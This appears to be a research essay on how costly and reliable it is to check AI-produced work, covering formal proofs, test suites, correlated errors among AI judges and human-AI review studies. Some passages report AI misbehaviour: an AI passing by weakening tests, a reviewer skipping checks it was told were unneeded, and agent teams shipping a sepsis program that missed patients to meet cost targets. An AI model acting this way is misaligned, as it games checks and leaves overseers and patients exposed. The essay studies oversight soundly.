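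The first question most clearly needs a person, because a small slip can change what a formal statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so someone who wrote "natural numbers" and forgot to exclude zero would have a false statement, which 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a formal statement that other mathematicians could inspect.

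Even when a proof is formal, someone has to check that its statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One of the most important results, about the zeros of the function in the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page paper but a formal statement of only nine lines, which builds on an existing Mathlib definition.

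If an expert needed a whole day to check each of the roughly 156 results with complete Lean proofs, the job would take one person about seven months. Those results came from what Leech and colleagues suggest may have been the biggest day in the history of mathematics. The checking takes skill, but there isn't much of it, and each result will need less as more definitions enter the shared library.

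A proof assistant doesn't help people understand a proof. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The result has a Lean certificate, so a reader can rely on it without understanding it. Mathematicians want an explanation too, but a business that needs only a correct answer may not pay for one.

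### What a test suite covers

Software developers rarely have a proof that a program is correct, so they rely heavily on tests. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and the original had about 535,000 lines. If the Rust version is about as long, a careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 1,300 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work, to read it all, so one person could not have checked the rewrite that way in 11 days.

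Tests work unusually well for checking a rewrite of an existing program. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so programmers can run the tests they wrote for the old version on the new one with very little extra work. A new product has no earlier version to compare against.

A test suite includes only the cases somebody thought of. Users may depend on a quirk that no test covers. The new program may run out of memory after a week, or contain a security hole that ordinary inputs never trigger. If the old program had a bug that its tests missed, a faithful copy has the same bug and passes. Passing tests also don't show whether engineers can understand the new code well enough to maintain it. And someone has to check that the AI didn't pass by weakening the tests.

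Proofs can cover every input, and AI may make them easy enough to produce for ordinary software. *Return to Moravia* (2026), an assignment at Brown University, tells students to expect much more code to come with proofs of correctness as well as tests. The students have Claude translate one of their earlier programs into Lean, keeping it as close to the original as possible so that they can recognise their code.

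As in mathematics, people still have to say what the proof should establish. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer must also specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but writing down everything a payroll system should do could take months, and much of that work is deciding what the employer wants.

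### Facts, translations and figures from documents

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives web search as an example of work that is easy to check, because a reader can click a link to see whether it is real. But a real page may not support the sentence that cites it, so the reader also has to find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim and decide whether the source is reliable.

Suppose an AI writes a briefing with 40 factual claims, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, which may be as long as an expert would need to write the briefing. A busy reader might check 10 claims at random instead. If two of the 40 are false, this reader will miss both 56% of the time. Even checking every claim won't reveal an important fact that the briefing leaves out.

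Checking a translation is probably easier than the same essay suggests. It argues that checking takes almost as much work as translating, because the checker would have to translate the text again. But someone fluent in both languages can read the two texts side by side and notice a missing "not" without writing a new version. The checker still needs most of the translator's skills, so this is little help to a client who can't read the original.

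In another of the essay's examples, an AI must copy one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To check an answer, a person has to open the file, find the table and read the number. *The Checking Problem*, by contrast, treats confirming a copied figure as much easier than finding it. Both can be right, because the effort of checking depends on what the software supplies. If it shows an image of the table with the number highlighted, the person doesn't have to search and the check takes seconds.

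The buyer also may not need to check every file. If a person checks 300 files chosen at random and finds no errors, the error rate is very likely below 1%. This check costs the same for ten million files as for one million. It is enough for someone who wants an average over the whole collection, but not for someone who will make a large payment based on one of the numbers.

### Measured review times for professional work

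OpenAI has measured how long experts take to review office work. For *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues collected realistic tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared AI and human versions without knowing which was which. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to review an AI's version.

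These figures show when trying AI first saves time. Suppose an expert reviews the AI's attempt and does the whole task again if the attempt isn't good enough. If w is the share of attempts that pass, the average time in minutes is

T = 109 + (1 − w) × 404

ignoring the few minutes that the AI takes. The expert saves time once more than 27% of attempts pass. If half pass, the average is 311 minutes, and review accounts for about a third of it. If 90% pass, the average falls to about 149 minutes, and review accounts for nearly three-quarters.

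Better AI therefore turns the expert's job mostly into checking, and the job takes less time. Even if every attempt passed, a full review would take 109 minutes, so the employer could save at most 73% of the original time. An employer who wants to save more has to review less, which becomes more tempting as errors become rarer.

The 109 minutes measure effort rather than accuracy. The calculation assumes that the expert always recognises an unsatisfactory attempt, so it leaves out the loss from accepting a bad one. It also treats a failed attempt as useless, although an expert could often repair it faster than starting again. And it relies on averages, although checking a short care plan for a familiar condition is a very different job from checking a large financial model.

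### Advice whose results take years

People sometimes have to decide whether to use a piece of work before anyone can know whether it is right. An AI could propose a diet in one sentence and predict that it would cut the share of people who have a heart attack within five years from 5% to 4%. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need to follow about 6,700 people on the diet and as many off it for five years. Without such a trial, a doctor can still usefully rule out a plainly dangerous diet and compare the proposal with earlier trials, but those checks don't establish whether the diet would reduce heart attacks as predicted.

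A business strategy is harder to check, because the company usually can't run a trial. If profits rise after it enters a new market, they might have risen anyway, and a good strategy can fail through bad luck. A plan that depends on getting 10,000 customers within six months is easier to judge after six months, but by then the company has spent the money.

Delay also makes it hard to tell good checkers from bad ones. An employer can quickly test a proofreader with a page of planted mistakes. An adviser who approves two strategies a year, each of which takes five years to show a result, will have only 10 results after nearly a decade, all affected by luck. Such advisers may be well paid, but their pay will depend more on reputation and willingness to take responsibility than on a measured catch rate.

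*Benchmarking Real Work* calls tasks "fuzzy" when they are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it. The post argues that existing tests of AI contain too few of these tasks, and that long software projects contain more. If so, high test scores exaggerate how much of a whole job AI can do. But we can't assume that people are good at checking the rest, because the same fuzziness makes human judgement hard to test.

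The table compares these kinds of work. The ratio for professional documents comes from *GDPval*, and the others are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Kind of work | Standard | Delay before a verdict | Cost of checking relative to human production | What stays human for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit counterexample | Exact | Minutes | Very low | Choosing the problem, explaining the result |
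| Proof in Lean | Exact once stated | Hours or days | Very low | Confirming that the statement is the intended one |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Experts usually agree | Days to months | Low if short, high if long | Following the argument, simplifying it |
| Software with good tests | Exact for tested behaviour | Minutes for tests, months for some faults | Very low for tests, high for reading all the code | Choosing the tests, looking for what they miss |
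| Figures copied from documents | Exact | Seconds to minutes | Low if the source is highlighted, otherwise about equal | Checking samples and important figures |
| Factual prose | Clear for most single claims | Hours | Often about equal or higher | Judging sources, noticing omissions |
| Professional documents | Expert judgement | Hours | About 27% of the time on average | Judging whether the work suits the client |
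| Business strategy | Disputed | Months or years | Unclear | Choosing goals, taking responsibility |
| New health advice | Clear if a trial is possible | Years | Very high | Running trials, deciding what risks to accept |

These ratios compare the cost of checking with the cost of having a person do the work. Human checking looks much more expensive when compared with the cost of having AI do the work. The average result in the October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A few days of an expert's time can easily cost more than that, so human checking may be the most expensive part of the process even when it is much easier than producing the work.

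## Can AI do the checking itself?

An employer who finds human checking too expensive can have a second AI do it, or have the same AI recheck its own work. Whether this helps depends on how many of the mistakes the checker catches. Researchers often study this by measuring a model's generation-verification gap, the difference between how well it checks work and how well it produces it, though the term covers several different abilities.

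### What the gap measures

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between a model's ability to recognise a good answer and its ability to produce one. A model has a factual gap if it recognises a fact that it can't recall. A computational gap comes from problems like sudoku, where finding a solution takes more work than confirming one. A model has an aesthetic gap if it prefers good writing to bad but can't write as well itself. The aesthetic gap is the hardest to measure because there are no answer keys for judgements of beauty.

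Davidson and colleagues measured the factual gap by asking models about the same facts in two ways. For example, they asked for the final score of a basketball game, and separately proposed a score and asked whether it was right. For games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%.

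Comparing 50% with 80% or 88% exaggerates the gap, because a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. A checker's usefulness also depends on how often the proposals are wrong. If one in ten proposed scores is wrong, GPT 5.4 would give the right verdict on 81% of all the proposed scores, while accepting every one would be right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict from a checker's accuracy.

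They also trained smaller models on invented facts to see how the gap develops. The models learned to check a fact before they could produce it, and checking also held up better when they went on to learn other things. But after learning a new answer to an old question, the models gave it and still accepted the old answer as correct. A checker with this fault could approve a patient's old drug dose after the doctor had changed it.

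### Marking olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs offer a harder test. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading AI models write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 58% of the steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. The researchers then gave the same steps to 29 AI checkers.

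The best checker, GPT-5, averaged 87% across sound and faulty steps, where guessing would average 50%. GPT-4.1 averaged only 56%. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught about 14% of the faulty ones. Most of the weaker checkers also failed by approving nearly everything.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving.

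This comparison is a weak test, though. A model that accepted every step would be right about exactly the sound ones, so its marking score would equal its writing score without any checking. A higher marking score shows only that the model rejected more faulty steps than sound ones. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones can probably mark the same proofs better. But newer models also write the proofs, so a checker has to find different mistakes.

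### Better producers make subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how the producer affects the checker. They had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, all with known answers, and check solutions to them. Checkers accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easy. They often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions because their own were wrong. Of the correct solutions rejected on hard problems, 39% were rejected in a check that contained such a mistake.

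Checkers generally caught a smaller share of errors when the producer was stronger, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak producer, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may have made this drop larger, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend.

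Suppose a producer is right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of correct outputs and catches 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, the checker accepts 85.5 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 95.5% of the accepted work is correct. If a stronger producer makes subtler errors and the checker catches only 20% of them, it accepts 8 wrong outputs, and 91.4% of the accepted work is correct, which is little better than the 90% without checking.

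| Producer is right | Catch rate | Faulty outputs accepted per 100 | Accepted work that is correct | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 4 | 95.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 91.4% | 31% |
| 95% | 20% | 4 | 95.8% | 17% |

The last row is more realistic, because a stronger producer should also make fewer mistakes. It makes half as many as in the first row, but the buyer gets almost the same quality. For every 100 outputs, the check now stops one faulty output instead of six, and five out of six rejections are mistaken. In the customs example, the clerk's catch rate stayed at 60% as the AI improved. If the catch rate fell too, the value of a check would drop faster than the error rate.

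Using a better checker doesn't always solve this. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much smaller model as checkers and found that GPT-4o had little advantage on the work of strong producers, because both models missed most of the errors.

### Judging an answer and writing the standard

An employer can also have AI write the standard that other work must meet, such as an answer key or a suite of tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at this than at judging one answer at a time. In one experiment, they showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when it judged the words separately but 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fitted. A perfect score is 1, and both omissions and wrong inclusions lower it. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, it scored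 0.98 on both tasks.

Reasoning helped less reliably with software tests. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from a description of what a program should do, then ran the tests on programs known to be right or wrong. Tests by the open Qwen2.5 models caught at least 94% of the wrong programs but also rejected between 58% and 81% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 51% of correct programs without reasoning and 21% with it, while GPT-5.1's tests didn't improve with reasoning.

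The models usually chose sensible inputs and then got the expected output wrong. A test suite with such errors looks reliable if you count only the bad programs it stops. In the example above, a suite that caught 95% of bad outputs and wrongly rejected 60% of sound ones would leave accepted work 98.6% correct, but it would reject 54 of the 90 sound outputs.

Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys, models found wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For software, the best remedy was to run the tests on a program known to be correct. Discarding every test suite that rejected the correct program cut false alarms to about 5% or less, but this eliminated most suites. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the correct program's outputs raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69% for one model. A buyer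 who wants something new may have no correct program to run, and a single example checked by hand is a much weaker substitute.

### Mistakes that models share

A second AI checker helps only if it catches faulty outputs that the first one missed. Suppose the buyer in the example adds a checker that also catches 60% of faulty outputs, and rejects anything that either checker rejects. The first checker misses 4 of the 10 faulty outputs. If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 2.4 of those 4, and 1.6 get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the second catches only about 1.1, and 2.9 get past both.

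That correlation is the average that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models' task was to pick the better of two responses, and each was right in 91% to 93% of cases. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

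n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, n_eff is about 1.4.

Some of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If a label is wrong, three good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors made little difference to a panel of weaker models, but a few wrong labels matter more for models that are wrong on only 8% of cases.

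Other studies also find that AI judges' errors overlap a lot. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. By the same measure, individual people's errors overlapped less.

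An AI checker can also make the same errors as the model it checks, and then even a single check gives false assurance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Using one model's answers to mark another's overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the marking model.

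Evidence is mixed on whether a model from a different developer makes a better second checker. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to validate product labels for online shops, found that the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each judge alone. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage among leading models, whose errors were as correlated across companies as within one.

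Leading and weaker models made different mistakes, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models made more of them. On one dataset, a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the leading three.

Asking the same model repeatedly seems to help even less. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from a small model, which barely improved its marking of proofs. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

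Tools can reduce shared errors more directly, because the result of running a program or checking a proof in Lean doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But models may still share mistakes about what to test or prove.

### How much an AI reviewer checks

A checking tool helps only if the reviewer uses it. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up every figure in a short financial brief. It tended to check either all of them or none, so its checking depended heavily on what it was told about the error rate. When it knew the true rate and that rate was at least 10%, it checked every figure and missed no errors.

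The researcher then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in nine. When given the correct rate, it let no wrong figures through on the same drafts. By the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of loss.

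Adding a warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief. Its catch rate fell because it looked up fewer lines. The study tested only one reviewer model, on planted errors that may be easier to spot than natural ones.

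Sometimes it is right to skip the check. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through.

An employer needs a record of checked work to know when this is safe. After k checks in a row without an error, the employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. For the 140 clean briefs, that limit is about 2.1%, below the 4.5% at which a full check paid for itself. If an error were costly enough that checking paid for itself at an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would need about 3,000 clean results. The employer has to pay for checks to build this record, but can stop paying for most of them once it is long enough. The employer would have to build another record for each new kind of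 task.

### Who checks in a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which creates another way for checks to go missing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 with two less capable models.

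Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each programmer had one part to write and tended not to fix faults in the other parts.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write the safety requirements first. So an employer who replaces a human checker with several AI reviewers may still need to put one of them in charge of the finished product.

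The sepsis result reflects a choice as well as a failure to check. The agents had to catch 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, and a program that missed more patients saved more money. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and missing checks explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic.

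### Checks that AI already does

AI already does some of the marking in research on AI. Davidson and colleagues had a Gemini model compare answers with the known facts, and Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether it had tested the program. Research assistants could have done both jobs. In business, the case for replacing people is strongest for similar work, such as comparing figures with a source, marking answers against a key or running existing tests.

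When there is no answer key, researchers still pay people to mark the work. The experts who marked the proofs for *Hard2Verify* spent more than 500 hours on them, about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review. But anyone can now use their marks to test a new AI checker.

AI can replace a human checker without being better at the job, because it costs so little. All the AI sessions in *Counting the Bandages* would have cost $9.27 at list prices, less than two cents each. When the importer's AI made errors in 2% of customs declarations, each $40 check by a clerk lost about $21. An AI checker with the same catch and false alarm rates, at two cents a check, would gain about $19 per check. If it caught only 20% of errors, it would still gain about $3.

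The importer could still have the clerk check what the AI checker accepts, but only about 0.85% of those declarations would still contain errors. If the clerk catches 60% of them, the most the importer could pay for a check falls from about $19 to about $5. If the clerk tends to miss the same errors as the AI and catches fewer than about 29% of those that remain, false alarms would cost the importer more than the check saves, even if the clerk worked for free.

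## How well do people check an AI that is better than they are?

Once an AI has checked its own work, a person who looks for errors is worth paying only if they catch some that the AI missed. This is hardest when the AI is better at the work than the person. In experiments with such an AI, people who have its help usually do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

### Professionals who made good drafts worse

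Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Applicants needed at least a year of experience and a salary above $40,000, and Merali used a survey to screen out about 90% of them. Some participants worked alone. The rest could chat with one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. Experts in the same field graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if their grade was 5 or higher.

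Merali also had the models work alone on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. On these tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. People with AI averaged 4.34, and which model they had made no measurable difference. Those with weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, improved on the AI's work, but those with the strongest models handed in work more than a point and a half worse than the AI's own.

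Laziness can't explain this, because participants would have done better with less effort. Someone with one of the best models could probably have earned the bonus by pasting in the task and submitting the model's answer. Better models did make people faster. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%, so an employer would still gain something from them.

The flat line is less certain than the gap. It is based on one noisy average per model, and two models with extreme results, one high and one low, strongly affect the slope. A line drawn by eye through the averages rises by about 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in computing, more than half the rate for the AI alone. Merali's line is flatter because the regression gives more weight to models with more participants and adjusts for some people getting harder tasks. Better models may therefore have helped a little.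 But even on the steeper line, people using the best models would score well below 6.

Nobody knows why people lowered the quality. They may have asked the AI about parts of the task and assembled the pieces badly, or cut good material that they didn't understand. Submissions graded 0 or 1, which usually ignored the instructions or showed signs of bot use, earned nothing, so participants who knew this may have rewritten the AI's text to look like their own. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a similar earlier trial with 300 professional translators, grades rose along with speed, so the result may depend on the type of work.

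The trial is also an imperfect test of checking. It measures what happens when an employer lets someone who is weaker at the task than the AI make the final decision. Participants produced and revised work but never received a finished report to check, so the trial does not show what share of errors people would catch.

### The pattern across hundreds of experiments

Merali's result is consistent with earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI that did not generate text. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

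The average includes both gains and losses. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

One experiment in the collection shows the split using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

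These systems are now old, so the same researchers repeated the exercise with generative AI only (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Much stronger AI therefore hadn't removed the loss. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers can't say whether dividing the work caused this.

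Most of these experiments may understate how well people can do with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, most of which gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A professional who works with the same AI for years might therefore do better than a volunteer who uses it for an hour. But someone has to find out which answers were right, which is slow or impossible for work such as business strategy.

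A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone only by replacing some of its right answers with worse ones, which is needless overriding. Over-reliance is the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong answer that the person could have caught. Poor routing happens before checking begins, when an employer or a program sends people cases where they can't improve on the AI's answer and leaves out cases where they can. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, telling people to trust the AI more should reduce needless overriding, but it makes over-reliance more likely.

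### Specialists who reject right answers

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions still diagnosed less accurately than GPT-5 alone. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, read difficult cases and listed up to three diagnoses for each. Those without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. The others answered alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their lists. Their final lists included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

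The missing 20 points were lost mostly because doctors kept wrong answers when GPT-5 had the right one. This could have happened in 178 cases, and the doctors corrected their answer in 85 of them and left it wrong in 93. Wrong suggestions led them to abandon only one of 69 answers that were right at first. Warning this group not to trust the AI too much would therefore have been bad advice.

Specialists were no more likely than other doctors to take up good suggestions, though a trial of this size could have missed a difference. The doctors had to commit to an answer first, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The cases were also tidy summaries with one diagnosis each, and a doctor's caution might be justified more often with a real patient whose notes are incomplete. Bentegeac and colleagues describe another trial in which doctors worked with an AI in two more collaborative ways.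 They scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. Better process design can apparently close much of the gap, but the doctors in that trial also scored lower than the AI.

Experts may also reject right answers because their own are wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first thought it had failed several more, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the AI's answer matched the corrected solution.

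If three of the 50 reference solutions contained errors, the original marking would have given the AI 46 out of 50, and three of its four apparent mistakes would have been the experts'. These specialists had chosen the problems themselves and had time to prepare the answers. A reviewer who redoes a calculation in an afternoon would probably make more mistakes. When such a reviewer disagrees with an AI that is almost always right, the error is more likely to be in the review.

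The comparison is still useful. The physicists found their errors because they rechecked the cases where their answers differed from the AI's, rather than assuming that either side was right. They had less reason to recheck problems where the AI agreed with them, but a shared error was unlikely because the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess. Agreement on a yes-or-no question would have been much weaker evidence that both were right.

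### Asking people about the wrong cases

To keep people from overriding the AI needlessly, an employer could accept its answer in most cases and ask a person only about the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with 1,886 questions and more than 420 people. Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either alone. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three people answered each question without help.

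On the 952 questions that the researchers kept for the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions and could easily be luck. The researchers calculate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

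People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have produced a score of 77.8%. These figures imply that people were wrong and the AI right on about 28%. Using the human answer every time would therefore have introduced about three errors for each one it corrected. Without a good way to tell the two kinds of question apart, it is best to keep the AI's answer every time.

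Xu and colleagues tried using confidence to decide when to rely on the AI's answer. In the simplest version, the system used the AI's answer unless the AI's stated confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers set using a separate group of questions. Other versions also used people's confidence. Every version used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

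The researchers also tried routing parts of questions to people, which they call subtask delegation. For 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People then answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined the answers into a final one. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on fact-finding. But it lowered accuracy by about 42 points on a test of graduate-level science and got every question wrong on all three deception tests. Each result comes from a small group of questions.

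An AI that decides what people should check can leave out the part that matters, which is why the deception tests failed. GPT-5-mini was asked whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously. It divided up the gardening advice instead, so nobody had the job of judging whether the AI was being deceptive.

Xu and colleagues' human raters were mostly lay people, and GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, far behind the best models now. Experts might correct more of an AI's mistakes, and a newer AI would leave fewer to correct. In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which used newer models but raters who were no more expert. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its answer dishonest.

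People had more opportunity to correct the AI this time. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who picked the right answer whenever the group or Sonnet had it would have scored 78%. However, the researchers deliberately chose tests on which models scored below 70%, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people could correct an AI in ordinary work.

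Even with this larger opportunity, routing didn't help on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of assistance. For each, they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which should make routing look better than it is. Averaged across the combinations, routing still scored 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources for every question. Routing by subject rather than confidence found more of the AI's wrong answers that people could correct, but also replaced more of its right ones.

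### Accepting wrong answers

People who see an AI's answer before giving their own may stop being able to correct it. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. With this "top-2 assistance", human accuracy on the test portion of the same low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from questions the AI had got right, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

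Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three suggestions in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. With this help, overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but people answered more like the AI. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the AI got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

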